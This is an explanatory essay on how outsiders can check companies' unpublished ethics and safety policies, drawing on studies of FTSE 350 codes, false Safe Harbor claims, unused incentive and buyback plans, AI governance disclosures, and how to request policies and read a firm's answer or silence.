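# Verifying unpublished corporate ethics and safety policies

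## What a firm claims when it says it has an unpublished policy

A code of ethics sets out how a company's managers and staff should behave. Some companies publish theirs on their website, and others keep it inside the firm. Firms also say they have safety policies, audit procedures and testing standards that the public cannot read. In research published in 2023, the Institute of Business Ethics, a British charity that advises companies on ethics programmes, looked for the codes of the FTSE 350, roughly the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. It found codes online for 189 of the companies and none for the other 161.

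Larger companies were much more likely to have a public code. In the FTSE 100, 90% had one, compared with 40% in the FTSE 250, the tier below, so about 150 of the 161 companies for which the institute found no public code are in the FTSE 250. According to Chris Cowton, then the institute's associate director, some of the 161 presumably have no code and others keep theirs private. He also allowed that his colleagues might have missed a few public codes. An outsider searching the web would find no code in any of these cases, and Cowton doesn't estimate how many companies fall into each group.

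People who report how many companies have a code of ethics can easily confuse "no public code" with "no code". In May 2023, Saunders's *Lots done but more to do on FTSE 350 codes* (2023) described 90 of the FTSE 100 as "having codes", although her institute had counted only the public ones. Two months earlier, the Institute of Business Ethics' *More top firms than ever before have a code of ethics* (2023) reported that 88 of the FTSE 100 had "adopted" a code, up from 81. The 81 comes from the Institute of Business Ethics' *FTSE 100 Codes of Ethics* (2021), which listed 19 companies with no publicly available code. Dondé's *Embedding Business Ethics* (2020) put the figure for 2019 at 75%. Some of the companies behind this rise may have written their first code in those years, while others may have published one that their staff had already used for a decade.

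In 2019 research on 242 large firms in five countries, the Institute of Business Ethics (2020) found 31 without a public code, 25 of them British. Every Spanish company published a code, as did nearly all the French and Italian ones. It seems unlikely that a quarter of the FTSE 100 had no code at all, so part of the gap is probably a difference in publishing habits, though legal requirements also differ between countries.

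KPMG's *Swiss Codes of Conduct* (2016) counts codes in two ways. For 200 of the world's largest companies, the researchers checked each website, telephoned any firm whose site mentioned no code, and reached a conclusion only after examining a copy. For the 50 largest listed Swiss companies, they checked only websites. They found 42 codes and wrote that several of the other companies had none and so fell short of Swiss best practice, but a website search cannot establish that a company has no code. They also compared the Swiss result of 84% with the global result of 76%, although the first is the share of firms with a published code and the second is the share with any code. Ljungdahl also relied on websites in *The 'Transatlantic Divide'*, which covers 75 American, European and Swedish companies, but he was more careful and noted that some might have internal codes he had missed.

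### Codes, policies, procedures and standards

*The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) defines a business code as a distinct and formal document that a company develops to guide the conduct of at least its managers and employees on multiple issues. This definition excludes documents that cover a single topic, such as private use of the internet at work, and documents that bind a single department. *An Analysis of Corporate Ethical Code Studies* (Stevens, 1994) separates company codes from mission statements, which describe a firm's purpose and strategy, and from professional codes, which guide the members of an occupation. Stevens concedes that these distinctions are often unclear.

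More specific documents sit below the code. Corran Cells, an invented maker of e-bike batteries, might include the sentence "We never put a customer at risk" in its code of ethics. A policy is the firm's rule on one subject, for example that no batch of batteries leaves the factory untested. A procedure sets out the steps and who takes them. The shift supervisor pulls twenty cells from each batch, a technician heats them, and the quality manager signs the release form. A standard sets the level to reach, for instance that no cell may catch fire within thirty minutes at 130 degrees.

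Firms do not keep to this vocabulary. Ljungdahl lists "business principles", "ethical guidelines" and "corporate policy" among the names companies give to what he calls a code of conduct, and Stevens describes codes that run from one paragraph to more than fifty pages. A company that mentions its "policy" may therefore mean a slogan or a manual, and finding out which is a useful step before checking anything.

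An unpublished policy is any written rule or code that a firm says it holds but that the public cannot read, in whole or in part. Even a firm with an excellent public code may have dozens. Half of the Swiss codes that KPMG read refer to at least one more detailed policy. The OECD's *Codes of Corporate Conduct* (2001), a study of 246 codes from companies, trade associations and other bodies, warns that the text of a code may be only the "tip of the iceberg". Some organisations issued a short statement of values and put the working detail into separate manuals for employees, which they did not always send to the OECD.

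### Five claims in one phrase

Suppose Corran Cells states on its website that it has "a strict internal safety policy", and publishes nothing more. A trusting reader will take five things from that phrase:

1. The policy exists as a written document.
2. Its text is as strict as the firm says.
3. Someone with authority formally adopted it.
4. Staff follow it.
5. It makes the batteries safer.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. If a firm shows a journalist the policy's cover and contents page on a video call, the journalist knows that a document exists, but not whether it requires tests in every case or only "where practicable".

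An investor who reads a whole policy and finds it strict may be reading a draft that the quality manager wrote to satisfy a customer's questionnaire and never submitted for approval. Kaptein and Schwartz treat approval as part of what makes a code "formal", and say the board should approve a code that applies to management and all employees. For a narrower policy, approval by the executive in charge may be enough. In either case, someone with the power to bind the factory must have approved the policy, on a date the firm can name.

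Board minutes can prove that the directors of Corran Cells approved the policy in March, but they are not evidence of what happened on the night shift in October, when an order was late and the test oven had broken down. The separation of a firm's formal policy from its daily practice is called decoupling, and researchers have tried to measure how common it is. Decoupling need not involve a lie, since the directors may sincerely believe that every batch goes through the oven because nobody has told them otherwise.

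Staff may also test every batch exactly as the policy requires, yet the batteries may still catch fire because the fault is in the charger. Research on codes in general gives little reason to assume that they have an effect. Kaptein and Schwartz collected 79 empirical studies, of which 35% found that codes were effective, 16% found a weak relationship, 33% found no significant relationship and 14% had mixed results. One study suggested that codes could do harm. They attribute much of this variation to differing definitions and methods. In 61% of the studies, researchers asked people for their perceptions of practice, which are weak evidence of whether anyone behaved better.

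The Institute of Business Ethics' *Quality matters* (2025) compares the institute's data on FTSE 350 codes with employees' ratings of their employers on Glassdoor. The researchers found no link between simply having a code and the ratings, but better codes were associated with higher overall satisfaction and better views of senior management and company culture. The study cannot show that better codes caused the higher ratings, and because the institute collects only public codes, the result may not apply to private ones.

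Some of the five claims can also be true when no policy exists. A workshop with nothing in writing may test every battery because the foreman insists on it, so a good safety record does not prove that there is a policy. The more common mistake is to see that a document exists and assume the other claims are true. *Multinational corporation codes of conduct* cautions against this, and singles out investors who tick the box for responsible practice because a firm has a code.

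### Reasons for not publishing

Cowton suggests four explanations for codes that exist but that outsiders cannot find. The company may not have thought of putting the code online. The code may have been on the website once and since disappeared, which he has known to happen. The code may not be very good, perhaps because it is old; in the FTSE 350 research, older codes tended to be of below-average quality. Or the company may fear that people will hold it to account. Cowton knows the field well, but these are guesses, and he had not surveyed the 161 companies to test them.

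None of these four reasons justifies secrecy. A web editor can fix the first two in an afternoon, and a firm with a poor code should rewrite it. A firm may fear being held to its word, but that is why outsiders want the document.

Firms that defend secrecy tend to give other reasons: security, trade secrets and legal exposure. Security is a good reason to withhold particular passages. Nobody outside Corran Cells needs to know when the guards change shift, or how large a payment has to be before the accounts department checks it for fraud. Security can also justify withholding a whole document if nearly every line is that sensitive, as in a plan for responding to a break-in. Even then, the firm could publish the plan's title, scope and date, and the name of the office that approved it, without helping a burglar.

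Trade secrecy is also a reason to withhold particular passages of a policy rather than all of it. A competitor might pay for the details of a heat test that predicts fires better than other firms' tests, but the rule that every batch must pass a test before it ships has no such value. A firm that invokes trade secrecy for a whole safety policy is in effect claiming that its duties are as valuable as its methods, and there seem to be few cases where that is true.

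Legal exposure is a real worry, at least in the United States. Stevens reports that many courts treat a personnel manual, which may include the code, as a contract between employer and employee. She also cites a law firm's 1987 survey in which 11% of respondents said their code had become an issue in litigation. But most of this risk comes from having a code at all, since employees may already hold a copy and a court can order the firm to produce whatever they lack. Publication adds the risk that a customer or investor will claim to have relied on a promise the firm broke, but a firm that advertises its "strict" policy has already partly made that promise. The firm has the clearest legal grounds for withholding its own lawyers' advice, which can go into a separate document.

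A better argument for privacy is that managers will probably write blander guidance if they expect the public to read it. Guidance written for staff alone can describe real accidents and admit where the factory is weak. Stevens thought some codes were already little more than legal self-defence. The need for candour is a fair reason to keep a frank commentary inside the firm, but not to withhold the rules it is based on.

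### What different outsiders can obtain

An outsider with more access can check more of the five claims. Access depends mostly on what the outsider can offer the firm or threaten it with.

| What the outsider obtains | Who can usually get it | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public pages | Anyone | That the firm claims to have a policy, and in what words |
| Answers to questions | Journalists, researchers, customers, shareholders | A more precise claim, from a named person on a known date |
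| Confidential sight of the document | Large investors, major customers, some researchers | That the policy exists and what it requires; with the approval record, who adopted it |
| Records and staff | Auditors whom the firm engages, customers with a contractual right to inspect | Whether staff followed the policy in the places and periods examined |
| Legal compulsion | Regulators, courts, opponents in a lawsuit | Any of the above, including material that the firm would prefer to keep back |

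The table omits safer batteries because the evidence for them comes from fire reports and returned goods. The middle column is only a rough guide. A customer who buys a third of Corran Cells' output can insist on an inspection, but a cyclist who writes in to ask for one may get a form letter or no reply, and that silence is weak evidence about the policy.

The people with the most access to an unpublished policy often face the tightest limits on discussing it. An investor who reads the policy in confidence has usually signed an agreement not to describe it, and an auditor reports first to the client. The public may then learn that someone checked the policy, but not what that person examined or which of the five claims the check covered.

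Assurance is the degree of justified confidence that an independent check gives to someone who relies on it. Each check gives assurance only about the claim it tests. An auditor who has compared the text of the policy with the firm's description of it gives assurance about the text, but not about whether the night shift follows it. Assurance also depends as much on the checker's independence as on their access. The quality manager at Corran Cells has read the whole policy and watched the tests, but she works for the firm, so her word that all is well adds very little to the claim on its website.

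## How often claimed policies are missing or not followed

There doesn't seem to be a direct measure of how often claims like Corran Cells's turn out to be false. A researcher would need a sample of firms with unpublished safety policies and a way to find out the truth about each one, and firms that keep a policy private have little reason to help. Researchers have instead tested claims that can be checked against an outside record, such as a government membership list or the share grants that companies disclose to their shareholders. The failure rates they found range from about one in seven to about two in three, partly because they tested different claims.

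### Members that were no longer members

Safe Harbor was an agreement between the European Commission and the US Department of Commerce. It let American organisations receive personal data from Europe if they joined a public list and declared that they followed seven privacy principles. Organisations certified themselves and had to renew the certification every year.

*The US Safe Harbor* (2008), by the Australian consultancy Galexia, compared the whole Safe Harbor list with what organisations said on their websites. The list had 1,597 entries but only 1,109 current members, because it included duplicates, organisations that no longer existed and others that had not renewed. Galexia found 206 organisations that falsely claimed to be members, many of them for years. If every current member also advertised its membership, 206 of 1,315 claims were false, or about 16%. The true share was probably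 somewhat higher, since some members never mentioned Safe Harbor in their privacy policies.

The number of false claims later doubled. Connolly (2013), in *EU/US Safe Harbor*, told a European Parliament committee that Galexia had found 208 false claims in 2008 (two more than in the original report), 331 in 2010 and 427 in September 2013. The scheme had also grown, and he put the false share in 2013 at one claim in seven, so the rate had hardly changed since 2008.

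A claim can be true when a firm publishes it and become false later. In October 2009 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator, announced settlements with six companies that had falsely claimed Safe Harbor membership. According to Foley & Lardner's *FTC Obtains Consent Orders Against Companies Claiming to Be Safe Harbor Certified*, all six had reportedly once been members in good standing. They let their certification lapse and left the claim in their privacy policies. These six cases can't show how the other 200 arose. The same thing would happen at Corran Cells if the directors approved a safety policy in 2019 and a later manager withdrew it, but the claim stayed on the website. An outsider who asks only whether the policy exists may get an honest yes from someone who remembers 2019, so it is better to ask when the firm last reviewed it.

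Regulators did little to correct these claims. The FTC brought six cases, equal to about 3% of the 206 false claims, so the lack of a regulatory challenge was very weak evidence that a firm's claim was true. Hunton Privacy Blog's *FTC Takes Additional Safe Harbor Related Enforcement Actions* (2009) reported that the settlements barred the companies from misrepresenting their membership of any privacy, security or other compliance programme. Connolly complained that the FTC had picked small companies and imposed no actual sanctions.

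Endorsements were not much more reliable than the firms' own claims. Of the 206 firms that falsely claimed Safe Harbor membership, 36 were also listed as current members by a private trustmark scheme. By 2013, more than a quarter of the false claimants had a link with such a scheme. A scheme could have checked each firm against the government's free public list. An endorsement adds evidence only if the endorser has checked something other than the firm's own word.

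Galexia also tested the text of the policies and found a much higher failure rate. It checked members against only one of the seven principles, on enforcement and disputes. To pass, an organisation needed, among other things, a public privacy policy that mentioned Safe Harbor and an independent body that consumers could complain to. Only 348 organisations passed, or 31% of current members. Some of the policies were two sentences long. The share that met all seven principles was probably lower still, since Galexia did not test the other six.

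In 2008, a European customer who had confirmed that an American firm was a member still had less than a one in three chance of finding that its policy met this principle. The numbers had improved by 2013, when more than 90% of members had a public privacy policy, although over 30% of organisations still failed to say who would handle disputes.

### Plans that boards adopted and managers did not use

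A reader with a web browser could have spotted the problem in the Safe Harbor cases. It is harder to find out whether a firm follows a policy it has adopted. The best numbers come from two researchers who studied promises that large American companies made to their shareholders.

A long-term incentive plan rewards a chief executive, typically with shares, for results over several years. Boards adopted such plans to show investors that the chief executive would do well only if shareholders did. In *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, Westphal and Zajac (1994) followed 570 of the largest US corporations over two decades and found that a substantial number adopted a plan but used it little or not at all. They later reported that companies granted no shares under 54% of the plans. They could tell because companies report the grants in proxy statements, which go to shareholders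 before a vote.

Here the firm had a written plan and had formally adopted it, but the fourth claim, that the firm follows the policy, was false. This is a clear case of decoupling, and any shareholder could have seen it in public filings.

The same researchers, Westphal and Zajac, then studied share buybacks in *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (2001). When a company announces a buyback, its board has approved a written plan to buy a stated number of its own shares. The study covered 412 large and medium-sized US companies, which adopted 544 such plans between September 1986 and December 1990. For each year after a plan was adopted, the researchers divided the number of shares the company bought by the number still available under the plan. They took the purchase figures from a commercial database and checked them against press reports.

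The average was 9% a year. At that pace a company would buy about 38% of the announced shares in five years and leave 62% unbought. This is consistent with their finding that an average of 57% of shares were left unbought under plans the companies had adopted in the previous ten years. The 57% isn't comparable to the 54% for incentive plans, which is the share of plans that were wholly unused, because a typical buyback plan was partly used.

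A company that buys fewer shares than it announced has not necessarily broken a promise. A buyback plan names a number of shares but no date, and most investors understand it as permission to buy. A company whose share price doubles has a good reason to stop. *Study: Some stock repurchase plans just empty promises* (2009), a news report on research by the finance professor David Ikenberry and colleagues, says that some companies announce "phantom" programmes they never intend to carry out, but that these are rare. Ikenberry thinks most programmes have sound economic motives. This is compatible with the findings of Westphal and Zajac, who measured how much companies bought, because a company can leave most of the announced shares unbought without having meant to deceive anyone.

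What counts as a breach of a safety policy depends on whether the policy permits an action or requires it. If Corran Cells' policy says that managers "may" hold back a batch for testing, they can go a year without a single test and not breach it, but if it says they "must", even one untested batch is a breach.

#### Who decouples, and why nobody notices

Westphal and Zajac also asked which companies were more likely to leave a plan unused. Their main finding was that companies with more powerful chief executives bought back less stock. A chief executive who wants to keep control of the company's cash has a reason to announce a buyback and not spend the money, and a weak board will let him. They measured his power by how long he had served compared with the directors, how many directors had joined after him, whether he also chaired the board, and how many shares the directors owned. Companies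 also bought back less when their directors sat on the boards of other firms that had left their plans unused, which suggests that directors learn from each other that an announcement can be enough.

In the regression, a chief executive one standard deviation more powerful than average lowers yearly purchases by about 0.4 percentage points, from an average of 9. The directors' connections matter more, with purchases about two points lower where the connected firms had bought none of their announced shares than where they had bought all of them. Both effects are modest, and neither would let an outsider identify firms that fail to make the purchases they announce by looking at the board.

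In the 1994 study, companies with poor past performance were also more likely to adopt an incentive plan and leave it unused. Early adopters were more likely to intend to use their plans, while companies that adopted them late, when such plans had become normal, may have wanted mainly to look respectable. If this carries over to safety policies, a firm that wrote its policy before its customers asked for one deserves a little more trust than a firm that wrote one just after all its competitors did.

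Westphal and Zajac (1998), in *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, examined over 400 corporations across ten years and concluded that symbolic plans, which companies adopted but did not use, could raise the share price significantly. Such plans also deterred other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board. In a later paper, they suggest that the market did not learn because share prices had risen after earlier buyback announcements, so each investor expected the others to buy again. Finance researchers wrote about the benefits of buybacks but did not ask whether companies carried them out, so few people had any reason to check.

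Ethics programmes are more like safety policies than buybacks are, but the evidence on them is weaker. In the mid-1990s, Weaver, Treviño and Cochran surveyed the Fortune 1000, the thousand largest American companies by revenue, and published the results in 1999. Most of the firms that answered had an ethics policy, but they varied widely in what they had set up to support it, such as training, a telephone line for reports and an ethics office. In a companion paper, the researchers found that outside pressure tended to produce the parts of a programme that a firm can easily keep separate from daily work, while committed senior managers also produced the parts that affect daily work. The researchers relied on companies' own accounts, and companies with neglected programmes may not have replied, so the results probably understate the gap between policy and practice by an unknown amount.

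### Programmes with no visible effect

The fifth claim is that the policy works. King and Lenox tested it in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), a study of Responsible Care, the safety and environmental programme of the American chemical industry's trade association. The association required members to commit to its codes, but at the time it had no explicit sanctions for those that ignored them. King and Lenox used the toxic emissions that factories report to the US government to compare members with other chemical firms. Members did not improve faster than the others, and on some measures they improved more slowly.

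An outcome study like this can't show whether members followed the codes and the codes did little for emissions, or whether many members signed and changed nothing, which would be the same kind of failure as the unused incentive plans. To find out, a researcher would have to go into the factories and look at what people did. Similarly, if Corran Cells' batteries catch fire as often as everyone else's, a customer can tell that something is wrong, but not whether the rule is inadequate or the night shift isn't following it.

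There is no usable failure rate for codes of ethics in general. A third of the studies that Kaptein and Schwartz collected found no significant relationship, but that is a share of studies, not of companies, and a small study can easily miss a real effect.

Other reviewers of the same literature reached different conclusions. In a 2008 review of twelve studies, Stevens counted eight in which codes were effective and four in which they were not. She argued that codes worked when they fitted the firm's culture and managers communicated them well, but not when management imposed them from above as a means of control. Her explanation is plausible, but twelve studies are few, and a firm with a healthy culture might have behaved well without the code. Helin and Sandström had complained in 2007 that research on codes and behaviour dealt with perception rather than action. Kaptein and Schwartz wanted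 researchers to follow several companies from before they introduced a code until after, which would address much of the problem. Yet nearly half of 100 empirical papers on codes published between mid-2005 and mid-2016 were mainly about the codes' content.

### AI policies and the problem of missing evidence

Large figures of this kind now exist for artificial intelligence, and people often misread them. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) presents the first results of the AI Company Data Initiative, which records how companies govern their use of AI. It covers 2,972 companies worldwide in 11 sectors, and most of these companies do not develop AI. The researchers favoured large companies and sectors where AI poses more risk to workers.

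The researchers worked mainly from public documents, such as annual reports, governance web pages and privacy policies. They used a language model to read each company's documents and fill in a questionnaire, instructing it to enter an answer only where the text stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample. The researchers also invited the companies to correct and add to the results.

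| What the company reports publicly | Share of the 2,972 companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| A policy to ensure that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| A formal registry of its AI models | 2.7% |

The shares fall as the questions get closer to daily work. This may be because companies announce a strategy and do nothing more, as with the incentive plans. But companies also have more reason to disclose a strategy than a model registry, which is an internal list of the AI models they use. Investors like to hear about strategy, while hardly anyone outside the firm asks for the registry. Even if every company with a strategy also kept a perfect registry, the share disclosing a registry would probably be much lower than the share disclosing a strategy.

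If half of the companies with a human-oversight policy mention it in public, then the 12.4% that report one would mean that about 25% have one. If only one in five mentions it, the true figure is 62%. Public documents can't show which estimate is right, because they don't reveal what share of companies with a policy keep quiet about it. The 12.4% isn't a firm minimum either, since some companies that claim a policy may not have one, as happened with Safe Harbor.

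Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO rightly recorded "insufficient information" when a document did not cover a practice or was unclear, rather than assuming that the practice was absent. They describe the remaining 87.6% as companies that either do not specify whether they have a human-oversight policy or state that they have none. These two groups are very different, because a company's statement that it has no policy is evidence that the policy is missing, while an annual report that omits the subject is almost no evidence.

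As with the FTSE 350 codes, the distinction tends to get lost in summaries. The researchers found that 72% of companies do not *report* conducting any assessment of AI's impact. Fowler, the foundation's own director of responsible business, writes in *The human cost of the AI governance gap* that 72% "do not conduct" one, although elsewhere in the article she correctly says that companies without a public policy on protecting workers either have none or do not publish it.

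An earlier analysis of 1,000 companies can be misread in the same way. Fowler (2026), in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, reports that among companies with an AI strategy, 76% had management-level oversight but only 41% made their AI policies accessible to employees or required staff to acknowledge them. She describes this as governance on paper and not in practice, which may be right, but some of the other 59% probably did one of these things without disclosing it, since few companies would think to tell the public that their staff can open a file on the intranet.

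Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO give two figures for the share of the sample that adheres to a formal AI governance framework, 28.7% in one place and 13% in another. The lower figure must be the right one, because they also say that nearly nine in ten companies name no framework, and they put most sectors below 15%. They also use 28.7% correctly, as the share of companies reporting impact assessments that also report a human-oversight policy.

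A count of missing policies should distinguish three findings: the firm says it has the policy, the firm says it has none, and the checker found nothing. The third finding is useful only if the checker records where and when they looked. It is stronger evidence that no policy exists when a firm with the policy would almost certainly have published it, for instance because the law requires publication. Most internal rules don't meet that condition.

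#### Accounts from inside technology companies

Interviews can reveal what public documents leave out. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), draws on interviews with 25 people who worked on AI ethics. Many were current or former members of technology companies' responsible-AI teams, and others were academics and consultants. The researchers also observed industry workshops and training programmes.

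Interviewees described companies that published AI principles but gave little support to the staff who were supposed to apply them. They said product launches took priority over ethics work, and managers rewarded what they could measure, which ethics work made difficult. Frequent reorganisations broke up the working relationships that ethics staff depended on, so these staff had to rely on persuasion and diplomacy with engineers and product managers.

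These interviews explain how decoupling can happen without anyone deciding on it, but they don't show how common it is. The brief claims that relatively few companies had made meaningful changes, but interviews with 25 people can't establish how many companies did, and staff who felt thwarted may have been more eager to talk. The interviews also describe the industry as it was in 2023 or earlier, so they are better read as history than as a description of any AI company today.

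### From a rate to a single firm

An investor who wants an initial estimate for Corran Cells has to use one of these rates, though each fits the company poorly for a different reason.

| Doubt about Corran Cells | Nearest measured rate | Why it may not carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy exist at all? | None | Silence in public documents can't supply a rate |
| Is its text as strict as the firm says? | 69% of members failed a basic test (Galexia) | Anyone could read those texts; nobody outside can read this one |
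| Is the firm's approval still current? | One claim in seven was false (Connolly) | Membership ended unless the firm renewed it each year; an internal policy may have no end date |
| Do staff follow it? | 54% of incentive plans granted no shares (Westphal and Zajac) | Those plans were about the chief executive's own pay; this policy binds the night shift |
| Does it make batteries safer? | None | Studies of codes disagree and mostly measure opinions |

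It would be a mistake to multiply the rows together (six in seven times 46% is 39%), because nobody has checked the same companies for both things, and a firm that keeps its approvals up to date is probably also more likely to follow its rules. Researchers also tend to study decoupling where they already suspect it, so the published rates may be higher than the rate for company policies in general.

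The choice of starting point matters most when the check that follows is weak. Suppose the investor begins with the incentive plans and gives Corran Cells a 46% chance of following its policy. She asks for test records, and the firm sends them for a week it picked in October. A factory that follows the policy could do this, say, nine times in ten. A factory that doesn't might still manage it three times in ten, because it happened to test that week or filled in the forms afterwards. Out of 100 such firms, about 41 would follow the policy and send good records, and about 16 would send good records without following it. The chance that Corran Cells follows its policy is therefore now about 72%. If she had begun with the Safe Harbor rate of one failure in seven, it would be about 95%.

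Now suppose she chooses the week herself and sends an engineer to compare the forms with the oven's temperature log. A factory that skips its tests might pass that check one time in fifty. Starting from 46%, she ends at about 97%, and starting from six in seven, she ends above 99%, so the rate she borrowed hardly matters when the check is this good.

These rates are more useful for planning a check than for judging a firm. They suggest that formal approval is weak evidence that a policy is followed, and that old claims need a date. A journalist who has only the 54% can't write that Corran Cells probably skips its tests, because that figure describes how American boards paid their chief executives decades ago. But she can use it to decide to spend more time on the October test records than on the board minutes.

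## Asking for the policy and reading the answer or the silence

Before writing to a firm, an outsider should look for public traces of its policy, because a precise question is harder to evade. If a journalist asks Corran Cells whether it has a safety policy, the press office will say yes, but if she asks for revision 3 of a test standard that the company's purchase terms cite by number, someone has to find the document.

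### Public traces

American securities law requires companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics for their chief executive and senior finance officers, and to explain why if they don't. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. Section 406 of the act directed the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the American stock market, to require this disclosure for senior finance officers, and the SEC added the chief executive. The current rule is eCFR's *§ 229.406 (Item 406) Code of ethics*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations.

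A company that has a code of ethics can make it available in three ways. It can file a copy with its annual report, post the text on its website and give the address in the report, or promise in the report to send a free copy to anyone who asks. If it chooses to send copies on request, the code may not be online, but anyone can still get it by asking. The annual report is therefore the place to look, since it will have either the code or instructions for getting it.

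The SEC first proposed that every company file its code. Some commenters objected that codes could be extremely long and full of detail that investors would not care about. In its final rule release, the SEC (2003) was "not entirely persuaded", but it allowed alternatives to filing because many companies already posted their codes.

The rule covers only a code reasonably designed to deter wrongdoing and promote honest conduct, accurate public reports, obedience to the law, internal reporting of violations, and accountability, a list that does not include product safety. A company with a longer code need only hand over the part that deals with these subjects and binds these officers. The SEC also declined to prescribe procedures or penalties. If Corran Cells sold shares in New York, a customer could obtain the chief executive's rules on conflicts of interest, but the oven tests would stay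 private.

Companies must also disclose waivers, which let one of these officers depart from the code in a material way. The SEC included "implicit" waivers, where an executive officer learns of such a departure and the company does not act within a reasonable time. Disclosed waivers are among the few public signs of whether people follow a code. But the company decides which departures are material, so the absence of disclosed waivers is weak evidence of good behaviour.

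When the law requires all companies to disclose whether they have a code of ethics, almost all end up with one. In *Characteristics and financial performance of no-ethics-code firms*, Persons examined annual reports for 2004 to 2010. She reports that all American public companies had adopted a code for their principal officers, and she found only 94 foreign companies registered with the SEC that had not. Of these, 71 were Canadian, including 51 in mining. She paired each of the 94 with a company that had a code, from the same country and the closest industry she could find. The companies without a code were smaller and more likely to be losing money (88% against 68%), and their chief executive more often chaired the board (75% against 52%).

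Persons suggests that the lack of a code may itself contribute to poor results, because investors take it as a sign of the chief executive's values. But 49% of the companies without a code had no revenue, against 34% of the others, so it seems more likely that a tiny exploration company with five directors had not yet written one. She also points out that a board could easily adopt a code modelled on a prominent company's. A "yes" under section 406 therefore does almost nothing to distinguish one company from another, though a "no" at least identifies an unusual one.

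Other traces come from documents that firms publish for different purposes, such as web pages. The Internet Archive, a non-profit library, keeps dated copies of many of these pages. If Corran Cells wrote "we test every batch" on its website in 2021 and had replaced this with "we follow rigorous testing practices" by 2024, the journalist can ask what changed. Old copies may also contain a code that the firm has since taken down. The date on a copy is the day the archive's software visited the page, so it proves that the claim was there by then, but the firm may have made it years earlier. The software also misses many pages, so a gap in the archive does not mean that the firm took a page down.

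Supplier contracts can be more specific. Large buyers often publish their standard purchase terms, which may require suppliers to meet a numbered internal standard. If the terms of Corran Cells mention "Cell Safety Standard CS-14, revision 3", the journalist has a title and a version number, which suggests but doesn't prove that the document has been revised. She can also ask suppliers whether they ever received a copy. If a supplier signed the terms but has never seen CS-14, she has good reason to doubt that the standard exists.

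A job advertisement can be evidence that a firm's policy exists or that it doesn't. If Corran Cells seeks an engineer to "maintain the cell safety standard and chair the monthly release committee", there is probably a standard and a committee. If it seeks someone to "develop our battery safety policy", the policy mentioned on its website may not exist yet, though the firm may only mean to replace an old one. Recruiters copy old advertisements and exaggerate, so a single phrase is a reason to ask the firm about the policy but isn't enough to establish whether it exists.

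### The request

With these traces in hand, the outsider can write to the firm. For Corran Cells the request might read:

> Your website states that you have "a strict internal safety policy". Please answer these questions:
>
> 1. What is its full title?
> 2. Which version is in force?
> 3. On what date did that version take effect, and when did you last review it?
> 4. Which person or body approved it, and on what date?
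> 5. Who is responsible for it now? Please give a job title.
> 6. Which sites, products and staff does it cover?
> 7. Will you send us a copy? If not, will you send the contents page and the section on batch testing?
> 8. If you decline any of these requests, what is your reason for each?

A firm that has the document can answer the first six questions in ten minutes, because most of the answers are on the front page. Without it, the firm would have to invent the answers, and a contract, a former employee or the firm's next reply can later contradict an invented title or date.

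Asking about approval helps the outsider distinguish a policy from a draft. Knowing the owner's job title gives her someone to ask for next time, and if the post has been vacant for a year, the policy may have had no one looking after it. Scope is the easiest item for firms to leave vague. "Our safety policy" may cover the factory in one country but not the contractor who makes 40% of the cells, or it may cover the safety of the workers but not of the batteries.

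She should send the request to both a named manager and the press office, and compare the answers. If one calls the policy CS-14 and the other refers to "a suite of policies and procedures", the policy mentioned on the website may not be a single document. That is not necessarily a scandal, but she would then need to ask for the individual policies and procedures.

She can test a firm's reason for refusing by making a smaller request. If the firm cites trade secrecy, she can ask for the same pages with the temperatures and times blacked out. If it cites security, she can ask for the part on customers without the part on guards. A firm that gave its real reason has little cause to refuse the smaller request. If it refuses and gives a new reason, she has learned that the first was not the real obstacle, although she still doesn't know what is.

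She should keep the exact wording of her questions, the dates, and the names of the people who replied. A later reader needs these to tell whether the company refused to answer or the letter went to the wrong department.

### What surveys of codes can and cannot count

Researchers have sent such requests to thousands of companies at once, and most companies did not reply. White and Montgomery (1980), in *Corporate Codes of Conduct*, used a questionnaire that a University of Michigan team sent to the chief financial officers of 2,000 American corporations in 1979. The team asked whether each company had a code, who received it and whether there were procedures for violations, and requested a copy. It received 673 replies, almost 300 with a code enclosed. White and Montgomery concluded that having a code was becoming the norm.

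The lowest adoption rate that these figures allow is about 15%, if the 300 or so companies that enclosed a code were the only ones of the 2,000 that had one. If the 1,327 companies that did not reply all had one too, but the 373 that replied without enclosing a code had none, the rate would be 1,627 out of 2,000, or 81%. Some of the 373 probably had a code and withheld it, and if all of them did, the upper limit is 100%. Neither extreme is plausible, but any estimate in between requires an assumption about the companies that never answered.

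Non-response bias is the error that arises when firms that answer a survey differ from those that do not. It is likely here because a finance chief whose company has an impressive code can look good by sending it, while one whose company has no code must either admit that or not respond.

The problem is easier to overlook when a researcher reports only a percentage. Patrick Murphy, a professor of marketing, surveyed the ethics statements of large American companies in 1992 and published the results in 1995. Of the companies that responded, 91% had a code of ethics. *Developing, Communicating and Promoting Corporate Ethics Statements*, a later paper by Murphy, reports that 235 of almost 800 companies replied. About 214 companies had therefore reported a code, so the true rate was somewhere from about 27%, if none of the silent companies had one, to about 97%, if all of them did.

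| | White and Montgomery, 1979 | Murphy, 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies asked | 2,000 | almost 800 |
| Replies | 673 | 235 |
| Companies known or reported to have a code | almost 300 (enclosed it) | about 214 (reported it) |
| Adoption if no other company had a code | 15% | 27% |
| Adoption if every silent company had a code | 81%, if replies without a code meant none | 97% |

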